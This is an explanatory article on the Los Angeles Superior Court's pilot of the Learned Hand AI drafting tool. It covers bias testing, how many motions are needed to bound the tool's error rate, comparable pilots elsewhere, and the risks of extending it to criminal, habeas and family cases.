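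Their assistant answers narrow factual questions, such as whether a sworn declaration supports the address in the complaint, and the researchers think this leaves less room for bias than open-ended questions would. Paper Notes' *LLMs on Trial*, a summary of a 2026 conference paper, describes a broader test of 16 models on 177,100 sets of case facts. The researchers varied 65 characteristics and found widespread, systematic bias. A related open-source toolkit, *JustEva* (2025), lets others run this kind of test on legal language models. Drafting a summary judgment ruling falls between the two kinds of task, so neither result predicts how Learned Hand would do.

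Chance can make the results hard to interpret. *AI and Racial Bias in Legal Decision-Making*, an account of a student research project from the Harvard Law School Center on the Legal Profession, notes that a model's answers vary with its version, the time of the query and seemingly random factors. The court would therefore need to run some unchanged files repeatedly to see how often the recommendation changes anyway.

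It should also check which group each change favors. Suppose it tests 300 pairs and the recommendation differs in 20 of them. If 10 of the changes favor each group, the software is unstable but shows no sign of bias between the groups. If 15 of the 20 go against the same group, bias is a more likely explanation, because chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven only about 4% of the time.

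Changing only the name wouldn't show whether other clues, such as an address, a witness's way of speaking or the lack of a lawyer, also affect the draft. The test eventually has to include the judge's final ruling too, since a judge might correct a biased draft or add to the bias.

Klapper's argument depends on someone doing these tests and letting others see the results. The company still doesn't seem to have published any, and Klapper didn't identify the people who have tested the product. Until the results are public, litigants know no more about the software's biases than about a judge's. Even a good result would apply only to the model versions the company tested.

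### How many motions the court needs

Suppose graders check a number of AI drafts and find no serious errors. How much that proves depends on how many they checked. If p is the true share of drafts with a serious error, the chance that n independent drafts are all clean is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest error rate that a clean result leaves open at 95% confidence, set that chance to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

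Taking logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n.

| Motions checked, with no serious error | Highest true error rate still plausible |
|---|---|
| 30 | 10% |
| 60 | 5% |
| 75 | 4% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 600 | 0.5% |

If each of the six judges used the tool on one substantial motion a week, a quarterly review would cover about 75 motions. Even if none of those drafts contained a serious error, the tool's true rate of serious errors could plausibly be as high as one draft in 25. Lowering that limit to one in 100 would require about 300 motions without a serious error, which would take nearly the whole pilot.

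Those limits assume that the graders find no serious errors and miss none. A single serious error in 300 motions raises the upper limit from 1% to about 1.6%. If the graders notice only 80% of serious errors, the true rate could be as high as 1.25% even if they find none in 300 motions. The motions also have to be independent, and 20 slip-and-fall cases that depend on the same precedent are not. The court also can't assume that a good record on demurrers applies to class settlements. If it divides 300 motions equally among four types, the limit for each type goes back to 4%, because there are only 75 of each. When the company switches to a new model, the court has to repeat much of the testing.

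The court has plenty of closed motions, which makes these numbers manageable. The main cost is grading. If one grader spent two hours on each of 300 motions, the work would take 600 hours and cost about $37,000 to $48,000 at Monterey's pay for research attorneys. That is 12% to 15% of the contract price, a reasonable amount to pay to find out whether the product works. Using three graders per motion would triple the cost.

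Graders would also learn how often research attorneys make serious errors, which nobody appears to have measured in Los Angeles. Without that figure, the court can't tell whether an error rate of 1% or even 4% would be worse than its attorneys' current rate.

### Courts that have published more

The Superior Court of Québec, a trial court that hears civil, family, commercial and criminal cases, published the results of its AI pilot in April 2026. Some of its judges had been using AI tools on their own, without the court's oversight, according to the court's *Artificial Intelligence Pilot Project* (2026). The court set up a supervised experiment instead. Its *AI Pilot Project Report* (2026) covers a two-month evaluation with 17 participants and 60 test questions for the tools that answer from documents. The court wrote separate grading grids for its more specialized tools.

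Québec's pilot was small too. Even a tool that answered 60 independent questions perfectly could still have a true error rate of up to 5%. But the court has told the public what it tested and how, so other courts can criticize or copy the method.

The Pakistani experiment was far larger. Ash and Mehmood publicly registered the outcomes they would measure: how many cases judges resolved, the quality of their written rulings, and their satisfaction with their work. Naming the measures in advance makes it harder to pick the most flattering one later. Los Angeles could still name its measures in advance for the final months of its pilot.

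The 6.3% gain in resolved cases is a poor forecast for Los Angeles, though. The Decoder's *An AI system helped Pakistani judges clear massive backlogs* reports that the judges had no support staff and that only about a quarter had ever used a large language model. An AI clerk should help a judge who has no clerk more than one who already gets memos from a research attorney.

The Los Angeles court has also helped with a rigorous evaluation of its own, the default judgment study. Its judges and research attorneys worked with Stanford's researchers on the grading rules, and the researchers published the court's mistakes along with the software's. The researchers kept 168 cases out of the software's development to test it on unfamiliar files. They are now planning a year-long study at the court, partly because people may rely on an assistant too much or too little after months of use. No similar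 study of Learned Hand seems to be planned, although the March press release about the pilot mentions the court's partnership with Stanford Law School.

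## Deciding whether to extend it to criminal cases

The Los Angeles contract includes a roadmap for testing Learned Hand beyond civil motions, in the criminal, family and probate divisions, according to Mihalovich and Johnson. In criminal cases, the contract allows the court to use the tool on motions to suppress evidence and motions for relief after conviction. The court says it has not used it for either type of motion.

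In March, KFI AM 640 reported that the contract allowed limited future use on applications for relief after conviction. The station didn't mention suppression motions, which came up in the May investigation. Suppression motions make the possible expansion more serious because they involve people who haven't been convicted.

The company would probably have to build something new before the court could use the product in criminal cases. Every type of motion that Legaltech Hub lists for the product is civil, and instructions written for summary judgment would be wrong for a criminal motion. The contract has a few months left and there is no sign of work outside the civil division, so any criminal test will probably need a renewal.

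### Motions to suppress evidence

A defendant files a motion to suppress to keep evidence out of the trial, usually arguing that the police got it through an illegal search. The judge decides whether the officers had a warrant or a legally valid reason to search without one, such as the person's consent. The judge doesn't consider whether the defendant is guilty. If there was no warrant, the prosecution has to justify the search.

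Suppose an officer stops a driver for a broken taillight, opens the trunk and finds a gun. The officer writes in the report that the driver agreed to the search, but the driver testifies that the officer never asked. The jury will see the gun only if the judge believes the officer, and without it the prosecution may have no case.

In the supermarket case, the judge wasn't allowed to decide whether the stock clerk was telling the truth, but on a suppression motion the judge has to decide whether witnesses are truthful, generally after watching them testify. A draft written before the testimony would lack the most important evidence and rely heavily on the police report, so it would be likely to find that the driver consented.

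The papers for these motions are often short, which limits how much time software could save. It could still help with research, for example by finding decisions on whether a driver who says nothing has consented to a search.

If the judge wrongly denies a motion to suppress evidence, the jury may see evidence that the police obtained illegally. Many defendants plead guilty once they lose such a motion. They can still appeal the ruling but may serve much of their sentence before the appeal ends. If the judge wrongly grants the motion, prosecutors may have to drop charges against someone who committed a serious crime.

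### Relief after conviction

People convicted of a crime can ask for relief on several grounds, such as new evidence of innocence, poor work by their trial lawyer, or a newer law that allows a shorter sentence. They commonly do this by petitioning for habeas corpus. Catholic University of America's *Rethinking the Great Writ* explains that courts have used this writ for centuries to make officials justify holding someone in custody.

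The judge has to weigh a new claim against the record of the original trial. If a new witness says that somebody else fired the gun, the judge must consider whether the witness is believable and whether the testimony would probably have changed the verdict. That depends on how strong the other evidence was, and the trial transcript may run to thousands of pages. Software can find every mention of one witness in a transcript that long far more easily than a person can, so Learned Hand can help more here than on a suppression motion.

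Wrongly denying a habeas petition can keep an innocent person in prison. In most California cases, a prisoner who loses in the trial court can't appeal and has to file a new petition in a higher court, often without a lawyer. If a judge wrongly grants a petition, prosecutors may have to retry the case after witnesses have died or forgotten what they saw, and if they can't, a guilty person may go free.

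### The Racial Justice Act luncheon

The dispute over criminal use began with petitions under California's Racial Justice Act, passed in 2020. The act allows statistics about race and sentencing as evidence and doesn't require proof that anyone discriminated on purpose. The US Supreme Court had required such proof in *McCleskey v. Kemp* (1987), when it refused to overturn a Black man's death sentence on the basis of such statistics. Under the act, a prisoner might show that people of another race received shorter sentences for similar crimes, or that a prosecutor used racially loaded language in front of the jury. California courts are now handling a wave of these claims.

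In March 2026, Judges Yvette Verastegui and Olivia Rosales, who lead the Criminal Division, told colleagues at a luncheon that Learned Hand could one day help with the petitions. One judge who attended told Mihalovich and Johnson that after a prisoner filed a petition, the tool could generate a tentative decision for a judge to consider before denying the petition or moving it to the next stage.

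That judge called the idea "outrageous" and feared that courts would anchor on the software's first analysis, a problem critics also see in civil cases. The judge also thought the tool would stop courts from treating prisoners as individuals. A second judge, who remembered the presentation, wouldn't trust the tool even to summarize one of these petitions. Both judges spoke anonymously.

David Slayton, the court's executive officer, and Shlomo Klapper, Learned Hand's founder, then denied in interviews that the court planned to use the tool this way. A court spokesperson later confirmed by email that the contract permits it, "but that possibility has not commenced in any way."

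These statements can all be true if the court acquired the option without deciding to use it. A Racial Justice Act petition is a request for relief after conviction, so the contract may cover such petitions without naming the law. The luncheon remarks were probably more than idle speculation, because the speakers run the division that would use the tool. But the claim that they described tentative decisions comes from one attendee, and neither speaker seems to have publicly given her own account.

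Klapper's denial was about Los Angeles, but when he asked Riverside's court for a list of its most painful work, he gave the Racial Justice Act as one example. He told the reporters that a module for petitions under the act would have to be tested for bias and developed with the court, and that he has "even more hesitancy" about criminal cases. Those are sensible conditions, but interest in these petitions evidently came from the seller as well as from judges.

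### Where a draft would enter a petition

The tentative decision described at the luncheon would arrive at the stage with the fewest people watching.

| Stage | What happens | Who could catch a mistake in a draft |
|---|---|---|
| Filing | A person in prison sends a petition to the court | No draft exists yet |
| First review | The judge denies the petition or advances it | The judge and any research attorney |
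| Lawyers and briefs | The court appoints a lawyer for the prisoner, and both sides file briefs | The judge and lawyers on both sides |
| Evidentiary hearing | The judge hears witnesses and examines data | The judge and lawyers on both sides |
| Decision | The judge grants or denies the petition | Lawyers on both sides, and a higher court |

On a contested civil motion, the losing side has an evening to check the tentative ruling for omissions. A prisoner whose petition fails at the first review may have no lawyer to do the same. A draft that wrongly recommends advancing a petition is less dangerous, because the prosecution gets a chance to oppose it.

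Suppose 1,000 petitions arrive, 100 of them deserve to advance, and the software makes the right recommendation for 95% of the deserving petitions and 95% of the others. It would wrongly recommend advancing 45 petitions, which lawyers could then contest. It would also wrongly recommend denying five deserving petitions, and if the judges followed those recommendations, the petitioners would lose before a lawyer had looked at their cases. Overall accuracy would be a poor measure here, because software that recommended denying every petition would be right 90% of the time.

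A court could reduce the danger by letting the software recommend only that a petition advance. A judge or research attorney would read the other petitions without a draft. This would save less time, and a judge might come to treat the lack of a recommendation as a hint to deny.

Bias would also be harder to test than in civil cases. Changing only the plaintiff's name is a fair test in a slip-and-fall case, because race has nothing to do with whether the floor was wet. In a Racial Justice Act petition, the defendant's race is part of the claim, so changing it may properly change the answer. The testers would have to write matched petitions in which defendants of different races present equally strong evidence, and people would have to agree that it was equal. Klapper's argument that his machine can be tested for bias is therefore weaker for these petitions, even though bias matters most in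 them.

### Riverside's list of long files

Riverside's emails show that the court and the company discussed criminal work before the civil test had produced any public results. Klapper wanted to begin with a civil motion, but for criminal cases the court suggested he focus on "things with the largest paper records", such as death penalty habeas petitions and parole revocation.

A county court handles death penalty petitions because a 2016 ballot measure sent most of them to the trial court that imposed the sentence. In a parole revocation, the judge decides whether someone released from prison has broken the conditions of release and should go back into custody. The usual maximum is 180 days in jail.

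The length of a file is a good guide to how much time software might save, but not to whether the task is safe to hand over. Search tools could help a lot with a death penalty file because no judge can remember all of it, but a missed page can also do the most harm there. The stakes in a parole revocation are lower, but speed matters more because a person may sit in jail while waiting for the hearing, and a three-week delay is more than a tenth of the longest usual penalty.

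These were suggestions in an email exchange, and Riverside doesn't appear to have acted on them.

### The prosecutor and the public defender

District Attorney Nathan Hochman read the contract and told Mihalovich and Johnson that its criminal uses are his "greatest concern". He worries that an AI mistake could send someone to prison who shouldn't be there, or let someone "off". His concern about wrongful imprisonment is notable because his office prosecutes nearly every felony case in the county.

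He also distrusts AI's analysis because he doesn't know everything that goes into it. Learned Hand's links partly address this concern by letting a judge see which documents a draft cites, but they don't show why the model favored the officer's account over the driver's. A law clerk could at least try to explain that, though perhaps not accurately. Hochman's remark that AI "didn't go to law school" is less persuasive, because what matters to a defendant is whether the analysis is right.

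Elizabeth Lashley-Haynes, a deputy public defender in Los Angeles who specializes in the Racial Justice Act, said it would be "bordering on unethical" for a judge to review these petitions with the tool. She thinks the racial meanings of words in these cases are far beyond what AI can handle.

That probably underestimates current language models, whose training data includes slurs and coded phrases from far more places and periods than any one judge has encountered. Her objection is stronger when the meaning depends on the courtroom. If a prosecutor called the defendant an animal, the judge has to consider who was on the jury, what the prosecutor had said before and how the word sounded. A transcript records only some of this. A judge reviewing the case ten years later may also have only the transcript, but can call witnesses who were there.

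Mihalovich and Johnson also cite an analysis of COMPAS, a program that scores how likely people are to commit new crimes. The analysis found that COMPAS was more likely to label Black people a risk than white people with similar records. COMPAS isn't a language model and doesn't write drafts, so this is weak evidence about Learned Hand. But it shows that a court can use software in criminal cases for years before outsiders find such a pattern. A similar discovery about drafts for petitions that allege racial bias would severely damage the court's credibility, even if the judges had edited every draft.

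### The argument for using it anyway

Criminal courts may need the help more than civil courts do. In the Judicial Council's survey, judicial officers were far more likely to say that criminal cases had become more time-consuming than to say the same of civil cases. McCormack, the former Michigan chief justice, writes that trial judges in the present system must choose "between doing the job well and doing it at all". The consequences are worse for a prisoner with a good claim, who stays locked up until someone reads it, than for a company waiting for a summary judgment ruling, which loses time and money.

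Faster preparation might shorten that wait. In a June podcast interview, Judge Riff blamed the delay between a motion's filing and its hearing on the limited capacity of research attorneys, according to Daily Journal's *Not if, but when* (2026). He supervises civil cases, and it isn't clear that the same shortage delays prisoners' petitions. If it does, rejecting software altogether could also harm prisoners by keeping them waiting longer, and that harm is harder to see than the harm from a bad draft.

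The software could provide much of its benefit without recommending a result. The judge could read the petition, which is usually far shorter than the trial record, and use the software only on the record. For each claim in the petition, it would list the relevant transcript pages and quote the passages, including those that hurt the claim. This would partly address the objection of the second anonymous judge, who opposed even summaries. A summary of a handwritten petition might drop the one line in which the prisoner describes a juror's racist remark, but a judge who read the petition would see it.

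An index can leave out a passage, so an attorney would have to search for some claims without relying on it. The two criminal uses in the contract are both types of motion, so the public description doesn't show whether the court would ask for an index, a memo or a draft ruling. Hochman could probably accept an index, since he thinks AI is suited to routine, repetitive work.

Checking the lawyers' citations would be safer still. AI errors have already reached California's criminal courts. *AI led to mistakes in Nevada County criminal cases* (Johnson, 2026) reported that the state Court of Appeal decided in August 2026 to appoint a judge to investigate the cause of such errors in four cases there. The prosecutors could face sanctions. In neighboring Ventura County, both the district attorney's and the public defender's offices use AI, according to *AI used cautiously by VC prosecutors, public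 defenders* (Pacific Coast Business Times, 2026). Riff says Learned Hand flags invented cases and overstated ones. A criminal judge could use that feature on both sides' papers without asking the software who should win.

England is starting with criminal cases. In June 2026 the British government announced AI assistants for judges in the Crown Court, which tries serious crimes. They would analyze case material, do legal research and identify cases ready for trial, according to Scottish Legal News' *England* (2026). The UK government's *AI tech ambition to deliver smarter justice for victims* promises trials in highly controlled environments with clear standards before any use in court. But the technology didn't exist yet, according to New Law Journal's *Artificial intelligence roll-out to tackle Crown Court delays* (2026). The Law Society, which represents solicitors, asked for a thorough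 evaluation. So England offers no evidence that such tools work in criminal cases, but its government did choose research and case management over draft rulings.

Evidence about how Learned Hand performs in criminal cases might already exist in Michigan. The state's Supreme Court hears criminal appeals, and its *Pro Per Criminal Application for Leave to Appeal* (2025) is a form for people appealing without a lawyer. Learned Hand's announcement of the Michigan contract doesn't limit the tool to civil matters, but the public doesn't know whether the court's staff have used it on criminal applications. The Los Angeles court could ask, and the answer would be more useful than another year of results from class-action settlements.

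### Family, probate and eviction cases

Hochman's description of civil law as "everything other than liberty" overstates the difference between civil and criminal cases. Civil judges can jail people for contempt, and many people would rather spend a month in jail than lose custody of a child.

| Type of decision | What a person can lose | Does the court provide a lawyer? |
|---|---|---|
| Summary judgment between two companies | Money | No, but both sides normally have one |
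| Eviction | A home, sometimes within days | Usually not |
| Child custody between parents | Time with a child | Usually not |
| Conservatorship, in which someone else takes charge of an adult's affairs | Control over money, medical care or where to live | Yes |
| Motion to suppress | Liberty, if the evidence leads to a conviction | Yes, for a defendant who can't afford one |
| First review of a Racial Justice Act petition | A chance of release or a new trial | Often only if the petition advances |

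The Los Angeles court handles evictions on its civil side, and the Daily Journal's note on Riff in *No 'Horror' here* (Riff, 2026) lists them as part of his assignment. Limiting Learned Hand to the Civil Division therefore wouldn't keep it out of eviction cases, although the court has said it will mainly use the tool on other motions. A mistaken draft against a tenant without a lawyer could be harder to catch than one on a suppression motion, where a defense lawyer would challenge it.

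Family cases have the same problem. The Fresno judge who copied an invented case into a ruling was hearing a civil matter, deciding whether to protect a boy from his father. A custody decision also depends on impressions of the parents that don't appear in the file, much as a suppression ruling depends on impressions of the officer and the driver.

The roadmap in the Los Angeles contract leaves probate for a later stage, but Riverside's seven users already include probate attorneys. Using Learned Hand in probate may be reasonable for a memo on how to interpret a will, but a conservatorship can take away nearly as much freedom as a criminal sentence.

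Very little is at stake in some criminal matters. California treats a traffic ticket as a minor offense, usually punished with a fine. A better boundary than the one between civil and criminal cases would depend on how much a person can lose, whether a lawyer will read the result, and how easily a court can undo a mistake. By those standards, contested business disputes are a good place to begin, and the first review of a prisoner's petition is about the worst place for a draft ruling.

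### What the courts have decided since May

Neither court appears to have announced an expansion by early December 2026. The Los Angeles court's leaders seem to have last commented publicly in June, when the Daily Journal interviewed Riff, and the published summaries concern civil work.

Slayton said in May that the tool would stay in the civil division "until the court leadership is comfortable." He added that the court wouldn't extend it to other areas before finding it effective in the current ones. That is a reasonable minimum, but success on summary judgment would be weak evidence that it works on suppression motions, where the judge has to decide which witness to believe. Officials declined to detail the criteria they would use for criminal and family cases, and Riverside has set none.

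The court has made one statement that could limit criminal use. In his April letter, Riff quoted Slayton as saying that any exploration of AI "is limited to administrative or research support for judicial officers". An index of a trial transcript clearly fits that description, but a generated decision to deny a prisoner's petition fits only if "research support" covers anything a judge can still reject. If the court intends the narrower meaning, it could write that limit into the next contract and remove the option that alarmed the judges at the luncheon.

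The public has little say in whether the court extends Learned Hand to criminal cases. Zavala (2026), in *Artificial Justice?*, a column for the League of Women Voters' Pasadena Area chapter, urges voters to ask Superior Court candidates how they view AI in judicial decisions and what safeguards they would support. A candidate can promise not to use AI drafts in their own courtroom, but the court's leadership will decide whether to renew the contract and which divisions it covers.
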